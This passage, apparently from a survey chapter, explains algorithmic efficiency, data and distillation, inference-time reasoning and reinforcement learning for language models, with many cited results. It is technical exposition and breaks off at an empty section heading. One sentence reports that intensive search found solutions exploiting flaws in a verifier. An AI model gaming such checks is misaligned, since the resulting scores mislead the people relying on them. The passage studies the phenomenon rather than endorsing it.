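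The article gives a good reason to doubt that data matters as much for frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so removing the less useful text helps it. A large model can absorb much more, and heavy filtering may leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it. Larger experiments by Li and colleagues, with 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, had mixed results. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Li's team claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for its own dataset, but most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other.

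The experiment also understates the value of better recipes, since many of them matter mainly because they make large runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory. An innovation that prevents these problems may show no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP but be essential at 10²⁵.

### Synthetic data and distillation

The tests of the 49 combinations used public datasets drawn mostly from the same web crawl and did not include synthetic data. Developers rely heavily on synthetic data, especially where a program can check the result. For example, a model can write many mathematics problems with solutions, and the developer can keep those with correct solutions to train the next model.

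In distillation, a weaker "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, which looks like an efficiency gain of about 33×.

That figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Anyone starting from scratch would have had to train BERT and then DistilBERT, using 103% of BERT's compute in total. A company that already has a teacher, or can use somebody else's, does save compute, and it saves more if one teacher trains many students. But most estimates of algorithmic progress count only the student's compute, so they show a large efficiency gain even though nobody has found a way to create the capability from scratch with less compute.

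Ho says distillation also does much less to advance the frontier than ordinary efficiency gains do. An ordinary gain lets a developer use the same compute as before to build a better model than anyone has yet made, whereas distillation moves existing capabilities into cheaper models. He isn't sure that this holds for every frontier model, and sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

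Training a model on the output of another company's model can be cheap. *What I learned this week*, a set of rough notes also from Patel's site, guesses that a trillion tokens of output would be enough to capture most of what a frontier model can do. At Claude Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million tokens, that would cost $25 million. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in Transformer, estimates that smaller companies can multiply their compute severalfold this way. It also notes that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this illicitly with its models.

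*The sample efficiency black hole*, another essay from Patel's site, cites how quickly competitors catch up as evidence that data drives progress. Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI. Competitors can copy data, but not training tricks, through a public interface, so the essay argues that they would take longer to catch up if progress came from tricks. This is suggestive at best, because competitors also read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, and some may find the same tricks independently.

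Distillation can't explain all the estimates of fast efficiency gains either. Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic data, and still found very fast progress. He thinks data and scale-dependence were both important, but isn't convinced that either accounts for the numbers.

### Five kinds of algorithmic progress

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tries to reduce the confusion by dividing algorithmic progress into five kinds:

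| Kind of progress | Examples | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Better learning algorithms | Mixture of experts, optimizers | Apart from well-tuned transformers, probably under 10× since 2018 |
| Longer context | Attention that needs less memory | Very important, but hard to quantify |
| Optimization for particular hardware | Faster attention code, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20× over a hasty first version, with a ceiling |
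| Better data | Expert-written examples, distillation | Improves the best models by an unknown amount |
| New kinds of training and use | RL, reasoning, images, tools | Not measurable as efficiency |

By this account, learning algorithms themselves have improved only about 30% a year since 2018. Patel's article gives a similar figure of 24% a year for model recipes. Both are far below the usual estimates of 3× or more a year. Following Gundlach and colleagues, the post attributes the 3× estimate from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues mostly to scale-dependence. According to the post, the compute needed to run a model of a given quality does fall about 3× a year, mainly because of distillation into smaller models.

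It also disputes Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× a year, and suggests that he counts some progress twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity. It buys more chips, and delays in moving data between them reduce the figure to 40%. Engineers then rewrite the software and get back to 60%. The rewrite makes training 1.5 times as efficient, but the company's only gain over the previous year is the additional chips. Counting both the additional chips and the 1.5× overstates the total.

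The objection to Amodei is less convincing than the one to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. It assumes he meant a total gain of at least 3,000× over seven years. But Amodei gave 1.68× a year as his team's estimate from 2020 and 4× a year for "today", so he may have meant a much smaller total. He may also be counting gains from better data. And he can see Anthropic's internal results, whereas the post was written by someone who acknowledges having no experience of training language models.

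### Evidence from 2026

A small public project allows a rough check. In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that his training program nanochat could match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. He estimated that GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, so the cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* suggests one way to divide this up:

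$$600 = 6 \times 5 \times 2.5 \times 8$$

Only the total gain, a factor of 600, is measured. One guess that fits it is a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimization for the hardware and 8 from better data. Nanochat trains on carefully selected educational text, while GPT-2 used pages linked from Reddit. The example shows that a large gain doesn't require a long list of major algorithmic discoveries.

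Frontier laboratories publish much less. Cotra and Denain estimate from a fit that OpenAI's pretraining loss started falling about seven times faster in early 2026. Tenobrus, a METR staff member speaking personally and quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research and development. Better code in the training data could also explain part of the fall in loss.

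According to gw, OpenAI applied two years of accumulated research and made larger training runs at almost the same time. If some of that research helps more at larger scale, OpenAI can't separate the two effects just by knowing each model's compute and testing the new methods with the old amount of compute. It would also need to test the old methods with the new amount, which would mean using a frontier-sized compute budget to train a model it expects to be worse than the one it already has.

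## Reasoning at the time of answering

Better algorithms and data let a developer train a better model with the same compute. A developer can also get better answers from an existing model by spending more compute on each answer. Game programs did this long before chatbots. IBM's Deep Blue examined over a hundred million chess positions per second during play, and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was much stronger at Go when it searched ahead than when it relied on its network alone. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes two ways for language models to use more compute per answer. In sequential scaling, the model writes one longer chain of thought. In parallel scaling, it makes many independent attempts at the same question, and some rule picks the answer.

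### One longer chain of thought

A network does about two operations per parameter for each token, however hard the question is, so a model that has to answer immediately must work out the start of its answer with very little computation. Writing intermediate steps first gets around this limit, because the network can use them when it produces later tokens. To multiply 47 by 86, a model can write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then it only has to add the two results.

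A longer chain also gives the model a chance to find its mistakes. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model counting the letter r in "raspberry". It went through the word letter by letter and counted two. The researchers stopped it from finishing and added "Wait" to its reasoning. The model then reread the question, counted again and got three.

Extra room to reason helps a model only if it can use that room well. In 2024, just asking a model to correct its own reasoning was largely ineffective, so researchers had to train models to do it. RL, which the next section covers, is now the main way to teach this skill.

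### Many attempts at the same question

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

For a hard problem with *p* = 0.05, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one is right |
|---|---|
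| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

On a whole benchmark, the curve usually rises more slowly than this because *p* varies between problems. One group of problems may need ten attempts, another a hundred and a third a thousand, so the model can solve one more group with each tenfold increase in attempts.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. It reports coverage, also known as pass@k, which is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. On competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. More attempts don't help if *p* is effectively zero, though. The Pythia models, which probably saw less code in training, solved none of these problems even with 10,000 attempts at each.

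High coverage is useful only to someone who can tell which attempts are right. With *p* = 0.05 and a hundred attempts, at least one is almost certainly correct, but around 95 are wrong. Picking one at random succeeds 5% of the time, the same as making a single attempt.

Taking a majority vote over a model's attempts helps with some problems and hurts with others, depending on whether its most common answer is right. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 20% of the time, a large vote will almost always be right, but if it gives the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, the vote will almost always be wrong. Once there are enough attempts to settle which answer is most common, more attempts don't change the result.

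Brown and colleagues found this on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the coverage of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 82.9% to 98.44%. To choose among the attempts, the team tried majority voting and a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

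The result is very different when a program can check the answer. SWE-bench Lite consists of real software bugs, with a test suite that shows whether a fix works. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts, when the best single-attempt result was 43%. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model also cost less in total than one attempt per bug with GPT-4o ($10.80 against $39) and fixed more of the bugs (29.6% against 24%). However, for 11.3% of the problems, the same fix could pass the tests on one run and fail on another. These figures also assume that the user already has the tests, which is often not true of real software.

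### Trading inference for a larger model

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether extra inference compute could replace a larger model. They used Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. In one set of experiments, a verifier scored each step of a solution, and a search program extended only the promising partial solutions. In another, they trained the model to revise its answers repeatedly.

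The best method depended on how hard the model found the question. Revisions alone worked best on easy questions, since the first attempt was usually on the right track. Harder questions needed a mixture of revisions and fresh starts. Intensive search made results worse on easy questions because it found solutions that exploited flaws in the verifier. About 38% of correct answers became incorrect at the next revision, so a vote or a verifier was needed to choose among the versions. Matching the method to the difficulty gave the same accuracy as taking the best of many attempts, with as little as a quarter of the compute. That figure excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, which involved sampling 2,048 answers to each question.

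Snell and colleagues then compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters. To make the comparison fair, both had to use the same total compute for training and answering combined. Let *N* be the small model's parameters, *M* the factor by which the large model is larger, *D*_pre the number of pretraining tokens, and *D*_inf the number of tokens that the models would generate over their lifetime without extra thinking. If the small model uses *k* times its normal inference compute, the totals are equal when

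$$6ND_{\text{pre}} + k \cdot 2ND_{\text{inf}} = M\,(6ND_{\text{pre}} + 2ND_{\text{inf}})$$

Solving for *k* gives the exchange rate:

$$k = M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{pre}}}{D_{\text{inf}}}\,(M - 1)$$

The rate depends heavily on how much people use the model. For *M* = 14 and the three levels of use in the experiment, it works out as follows:

| Tokens generated per pretraining token | Inference compute the small model can use |
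|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times normal |
| 0.79 | 63 times normal |
| 22 | 16 times normal |

A small model that answers few questions can generate many extra reasoning tokens for each one before its total compute, including training, matches that of a large model. That allowance shrinks as the model answers more questions, because the extra tokens are generated for every answer.

The small model with extra inference compute usually did better than the large model on easy and medium questions or when usage was light, and worse on hard questions or when usage was heavy. On the hardest fifth of the questions, no way of using inference compute helped much, so inference compute and training compute weren't fully interchangeable.

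*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model with a well-chosen search method can beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH. Competition mathematics suits search well, though, because its questions need little knowledge and have short, definite answers.

### OpenAI's o1

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the first widely known model trained to reason at length before answering. One of its graphs shows o1's accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, rising steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for thinking. OpenAI didn't say how much compute each point took, so outsiders could see the shape of the curve but not what a point of accuracy cost. (A second graph shows a similar rise with the compute spent on RL.)

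ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, reports in *OpenAI o1 Results* that an early version of o1 took 70 hours to work through 400 tasks that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o solved 12% of the AIME problems and o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. A vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, a gain of about 5 points for each tenfold increase in attempts. Ranking 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%, or about 6 points per tenfold increase. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote among 64 added less than a point.

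OpenAI also entered a specially trained version of o1 in the International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many candidate programs and chose which to submit using public test cases, tests it had written itself and a scoring function. It scored 213 points, compared with the 156 it would have earned by submitting 50 programs at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, so the model could already write the winning programs, but the system couldn't pick them out within 50 submissions.

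### Making a model think for longer or shorter

When a model decides how long to think, it spends more tokens on hard questions, so comparing its long answers with its short ones is a poor way to measure the value of thinking. In 2025, researchers began to set the length themselves. Muennighoff and colleagues used a method called budget forcing. They shortened the reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it and asking for an answer, and lengthened it by suppressing that marker and adding "Wait".

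In "s1: Simple test-time scaling", the model s1-32B improved from 50% to 57% on AIME when it was forced to keep reasoning after it would have stopped. The exam has 30 problems, so the gain is two more correct answers. Accuracy levelled off after six forced continuations, and forcing too many could send the model into repetitive loops.

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made three small open reasoning models think for much longer on three sets of mathematics problems. For one model on one problem set, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average thinking grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. Accuracy also rose and then fell for every other combination of model and problem set.

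Ghosal and colleagues explain this statistically. Longer thinking makes the model's answers more varied. If the answer it gives most often is wrong, some variety helps because the model occasionally gives the right one. Too much variety makes right answers less frequent. They conclude that the early gains are an illusion and don't reflect better reasoning.

The decline is convincing, but the explanation of the early gains goes too far. *ThinkBit* (2026), a paper on compressing models, includes a clean test on Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model. The model had to answer MATH-500 questions after a fixed number of thinking tokens:

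| Thinking tokens | 1k | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.2% | 77.0% | 82.4% | 86.0% | 90.0% |

That is about 13 points per tenfold increase. Making a model's answers more varied can't raise its accuracy to 90%, because a model that accurate consistently gives the right answer to most questions. Letting the model think for up to 32,000 tokens and stop on its own added only 0.2 points. One heavily compressed copy of the same model scored 41.4% at both 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, so thinking longer may not help a badly damaged model.

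The two experiments are compatible because *ThinkBit* interrupted the model before it had finished reasoning, while the decline in Ghosal and colleagues' tests came from making models continue past the point where they would have stopped. Further reasoning raises accuracy while the model is still working towards an answer, but lowers it once the model has finished and starts replacing correct answers with wrong ones.

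The best amount of reasoning depends on the problem. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that the best budget on MATH-500 ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems to 7,500 for the hardest. The paper also reports that when the model reasoned without a set length, accuracy fell from 54.2% for chains of 6,000–8,000 tokens to 47.3% for chains of 12,000–16,000. This is weaker evidence of overthinking, because a model's longest chains tend to come from the questions that are hardest for it.

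The same distinction helps to explain conflicting advice about whether to use one long chain or several short ones. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, Ghosal and colleagues got up to 22% higher accuracy from a vote among separate chains than from one prolonged chain. But *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found one chain more efficient per token when it was about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens long. It makes sense to let one chain finish before starting another. Parallel chains may still be preferable when speed matters, because a computer can run them at the same time. In Wang and colleagues' test, voting reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times as fast.

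### Frontier models in 2026

Developers now usually offer several effort settings, such as low, medium, high and max, and leave the exact length of the reasoning to the model. *Mine Odyssey* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 180 tasks that require an agent to act in a spatial environment. Going from low to max effort raised the success rate from 35.0% to 50.6% and output from 73,200 to 249,900 tokens per task. That would be a gain of about 29 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens.

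The last step, from high to max, added 6.1 points for 105,100 more tokens, while the step from low to medium added 4.4 points for only 28,300, so each point took more tokens in the last step. The gain per tenfold increase in tokens fell much less, from about 31 points for the step from low to medium to 26 for the last one. The average cost per task rose from $10.47 to $19.21. If failed attempts are worthless, each completed task cost about $30 at low effort and $38 at max.

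More thinking can even make a long task cheaper. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in unfamiliar interactive environments that it has to figure out as it goes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the whole test, using ARC Prize's standard software around the model:

| Effort | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
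| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 |

At max effort, Astra scored far better than with no reasoning and cost about half as much. The likely reason is that a model that plans each move needs fewer moves, and every move costs money. Low effort was the worst setting, so a little thinking isn't always better than none. With different software that preserved the model's reasoning between moves, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, which left almost nothing for extra effort to improve. (A later section deals with memory of this kind.)

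The returns from extra compute seem to last longest where a program can check the work. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested several frontier models on writing programs together with proofs that they are correct, and found no plateau in performance across several orders of magnitude of inference compute. For an ordinary agent, two shorter attempts became better than one long one once the budget passed 22 calls to the model. For a system that broke the problem into smaller goals, the threshold was 1,200 calls, because the extra compute kept producing new pieces of the same solution.

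*TasteVal* (2026) measured how much Claude Opus 5 improved the return on compute spent on AI research experiments. The model did better with more thinking at each of four settings, but this comparison covered only six tasks.

The slopes vary so much that no single figure describes the return to thinking:

| Test and model | Increase | Change in score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
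| MATH-500, Qwen3-1.7B (*ThinkBit*) | 1k to 16k tokens | +15.8 | +13 |
| Mathematics, small reasoning model (Ghosal and colleagues) | 385 to 1,100 tokens | +5.1 | +11 |
| The same, after the peak | 1,100 to 15,980 tokens | −17.0 | −15 |
| AIME, o1 with voting (OpenAI) | 1 to 64 attempts | +9 | +5 |
| SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 with tests (Brown and colleagues) | 1 to 250 attempts | +40 | +17 |
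| MATH, Llama 3 8B, best selection method (Brown and colleagues) | 100 to 10,000 attempts | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Spatial tasks, Claude Opus 5 (*Mine Odyssey*) | 73k to 250k tokens | +15.6 | +29 |

Part of the variation arises because benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, so points are easier to gain near 50% than near the top. Claude Opus 5's figure of 29 points for ten times the tokens is extrapolated from a 3.4-fold increase, and the actual gain would probably be smaller. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores typically level off as a model thinks for longer.

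Newer models also perform better with the same amount of reasoning. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort used about 15,000 output tokens per task on the company's Intelligence Index, slightly fewer than the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that Sol scored 53.6 at its best on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, and 51.9 at medium effort. Most of its 13.1-point lead over Anthropic's Fable 5 therefore remained at that setting.

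### Tasks that gain little

*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models in 151 runs on seven benchmarks. It divided the gain in percentage points by the ratio of tokens used, so a gain of five points for five times the tokens counts as 1. The average was highest for AIME and also above 1 for programming and instruction-following. It was low for MMLU-Pro, where many questions mainly require knowledge. Thinking longer lets a model check each step of a proof, but it can't give it a fact it never learned.

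How hard people find the questions was a worse guide to how much reasoning helps. GPQA Diamond is hard even for experts, but reasoning was relatively inefficient on it, partly because strong models already did well without it. Raising GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort added only 0.3 points on GPQA and 1.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Some other models scored lower at the highest settings.

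Extra reasoning also adds little when a model's score is already near the maximum. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models could identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses. GPT-5.5 went from 95.0% at low effort to 95.6% at the highest, and Grok 4.3 fell from 93.1% to 92.9%. GPT-5 Nano, a much weaker model, rose from 77.0% to 84.3%. The paper's subtitle attributes the limit to the labels, and a model can't gain points by reasoning longer about a question whose official answer is wrong.

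A low score doesn't guarantee that more thinking will help, either. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can organise scattered information into a coherent hierarchy. Raising GPT-5.6 Terra's reasoning effort used 12% more tokens and changed its score by −1.0 points (95% interval −3.0 to +0.7). A majority vote over three runs tripled the cost and added half a point. Using the reference answer to pick the best of the three would have added 4.5 points, but the system had no way to identify the best run without it. Writing has a similar problem. OpenAI found that people preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

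### What reasoning was worth in training compute

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain of the first reasoning models. It fitted an S-curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. It used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model's score, then divided this by the compute of the reasoning model's likely predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, an ordinary model would need about 9 times GPT-4o's compute to match o1. The central estimate across GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems, including MATH, was about 10 times, with individual results between 1 and 100.

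Reasoning training itself added little to the bill. Epoch AI thinks these models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

The gain comes from both the training and the longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which helps separate the two effects. Epoch AI assumed that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training. Without extended thinking, it had roughly half the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If the total gain was a factor of 10, the model gained a factor of about 3.2 without extended thinking and another 3.2 with it. This comparison doesn't fully separate training from longer answers, because even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Extended thinking then multiplied its output by another 10 to 20.

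The estimate also varies with the task. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on mock AIME problems as on GPQA. Of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models, about 10% showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 points. Scores barely improved on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken, and on a test of creative fiction.

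Epoch AI suggests that reasoning helps most where answers are easy to check, because developers can train on such tasks and have worked hard on them. It also suspects that weak image understanding limits the gains on tests like GeoBench. Neither explanation fits every result, since reasoning models did notably better on another image-based test. The method also adds to the variation, because the same rise in score counts as a larger gain on a benchmark where scores rise slowly with pretraining compute.

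The factor of 10 is a rough estimate for mathematics and science questions. Epoch AI had few models to fit and had to guess which base model each reasoning model came from. It also ignored other improvements in pretraining, which may have made the estimate too low. Benchmarks tend to use tasks with definite answers, so the gain on ordinary work was probably smaller. A tenfold gain on such benchmarks alone would still be remarkable, because it is larger than the efficiency gain usually credited to mixture of experts.

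### Paying once or paying with every answer

A developer trains a model once, but thinking uses compute every time someone asks a question. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With that model, a direct answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and an answer of 10,000 tokens with thinking takes 2 × 10¹⁵.

Suppose the extra thinking improves answers as much as multiplying training compute by 3.2, as Epoch AI's even split suggests. The developer could instead train a better model with 3.2 times the compute, which adds about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it divides the increase evenly between parameters and data, the new model has about 1.8 times as many parameters. A direct answer then takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which is 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP less than an answer with thinking. After about 12 billion answers, the savings equal the extra training compute.

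At a billion answers a day, this would take less than two weeks. A popular chatbot that thought at length about every question would waste a lot of compute, which is a good reason to reserve thinking for questions that need it. But for someone with a thousand hard problems, thinking about them all takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP more than answering directly, roughly a ten-millionth of what the larger training run would add.

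Inference already used a lot of energy before reasoning models existed. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite Google's report that 60% of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021 went to running models. Long chains of reasoning also take more computation per token than the rule of two operations per parameter suggests, because the network relates each new token to a growing amount of earlier text.

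A slightly higher benchmark score can cost much more. In 2025, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, GPT-5 scored 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.51 per task, while Grok 4 scored about 68% at about $1. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5 scored 9.9% at $0.73 per task and Grok 4 about 16% at $2 to $4. These are different models with different prices per token, so only part of the difference comes from how much reasoning each one did. Paying four times as much for a better chance of a right answer may make sense for one valuable question, but usually not for millions of routine ones.

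## Reinforcement learning and how its returns scale

Developers use RL to teach models to reason at length, and also to train agents that write software and operate office programs.

### From a group of attempts to an update

RL with verifiable rewards repeats a short cycle:

1. A program picks a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a software bug with a set of tests.
2. The model makes several attempts. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
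3. A grader gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. An algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on text it has just written, so nobody has to write example solutions, and the model can find methods it was never shown.

A common algorithm for the fourth step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It gives each attempt an advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than the rest of its group:

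$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or −0.58. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in the two successful attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the six failures, in proportion to these numbers. Other results give other weights:

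| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

When few attempts at a task succeed, GRPO gives each success a large advantage. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. GRPO also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent version of itself.

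### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI didn't explain how it had trained o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the first detailed account of large-scale RL for reasoning in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company applied GRPO to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. Simple rules determined the rewards. One rule checked the model's answer against the known answer or test cases, and another checked whether the model had put its reasoning and its answer between the required markers.

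On the 2024 AIME, the resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised that to 86.7%. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, so the model learned from about 5.3 million attempts. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although it got no reward specifically for doing either. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped, so part of the gain from RL comes from longer thinking.

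R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. RL optimises whatever the grader measures, and the original grader didn't measure readability. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added fine-tuning on readable examples, a reward for sticking to one language, and a second round of RL that covered general helpfulness. The language reward slightly lowered performance.

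### A scaling law for RL

R1-Zero showed that RL works, but a developer planning a larger run needs to know how much more it would gain. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for an equivalent of the pretraining laws. Working mostly at Meta, they spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, chiefly training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They measured success on 1,000 problems of the same kind that they had kept out of training, and found that it followed an S-curve:

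$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

- *R* is the pass rate after RL compute *C*, and *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- *A* is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute.
- *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

A larger *B* means a steeper rise, because going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81^(1/*B*) times the compute. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues measured a *B* of 2.01 for their best recipe, which works out to about 9 times the compute. A version with an older loss (the formula that turns advantages into parameter changes) had a *B* of 1.77, or about 12 times the compute.

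The team tested common choices one at a time to see which moved the ceiling and which only changed how fast a run approached it:

| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A newer loss | Higher ceiling |
| Larger batches of problems per update | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
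| A larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Generating attempts continuously while training goes on | Mainly speed |
| How to average the loss or normalise the advantages | Mainly speed |

More precise arithmetic produces a surprisingly large gain. Developers usually generate attempts with one program and train the model with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. GRPO-style updates use the ratio between these probabilities, so small rounding errors can distort the training signal.

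The division between ceiling and speed is less clear than it appears in the table. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid them one at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling but differed in speed. The arithmetic fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in that test but clearly helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. Several of these choices seem to protect against the same failures, so one can partly make up for the absence of another.

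The law predicted the later part of long runs well. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely matched the results up to 100,000. For the mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. Such predictions help a laboratory drop a bad recipe early, which short-run results alone can't reliably do because some methods that look best in short runs have lower ceilings.

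Doubling the compute is still a short extrapolation, and the result gets easier to predict as the curve flattens. With a *B* of 2, a run that has made 90% of its total gain reaches only about 97% when its compute doubles, and many other curves would predict that about as well. *A* is the ceiling for one model on one set of problems. A better base model or new tasks would give a new curve, so the law doesn't put a limit on RL as a whole.

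A later paper, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found the pattern less regular outside mathematics. It fitted two laws to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. One law was the S-curve, and the other was a straight line against the logarithm of compute, as Meta reported for the training scores of its Muse Spark model. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions held up for mathematics but were often wrong for coding and planning.

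*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues against expecting scaling laws for arbitrary RL environments. Its experiments in the game Craftax produced accurate fits, but the best achievable performance didn't follow one straight line throughout training. Unlike pretraining data, which stay the same while the model learns, RL data come from the model's behaviour and so change as it improves.

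### What RL buys per unit of compute

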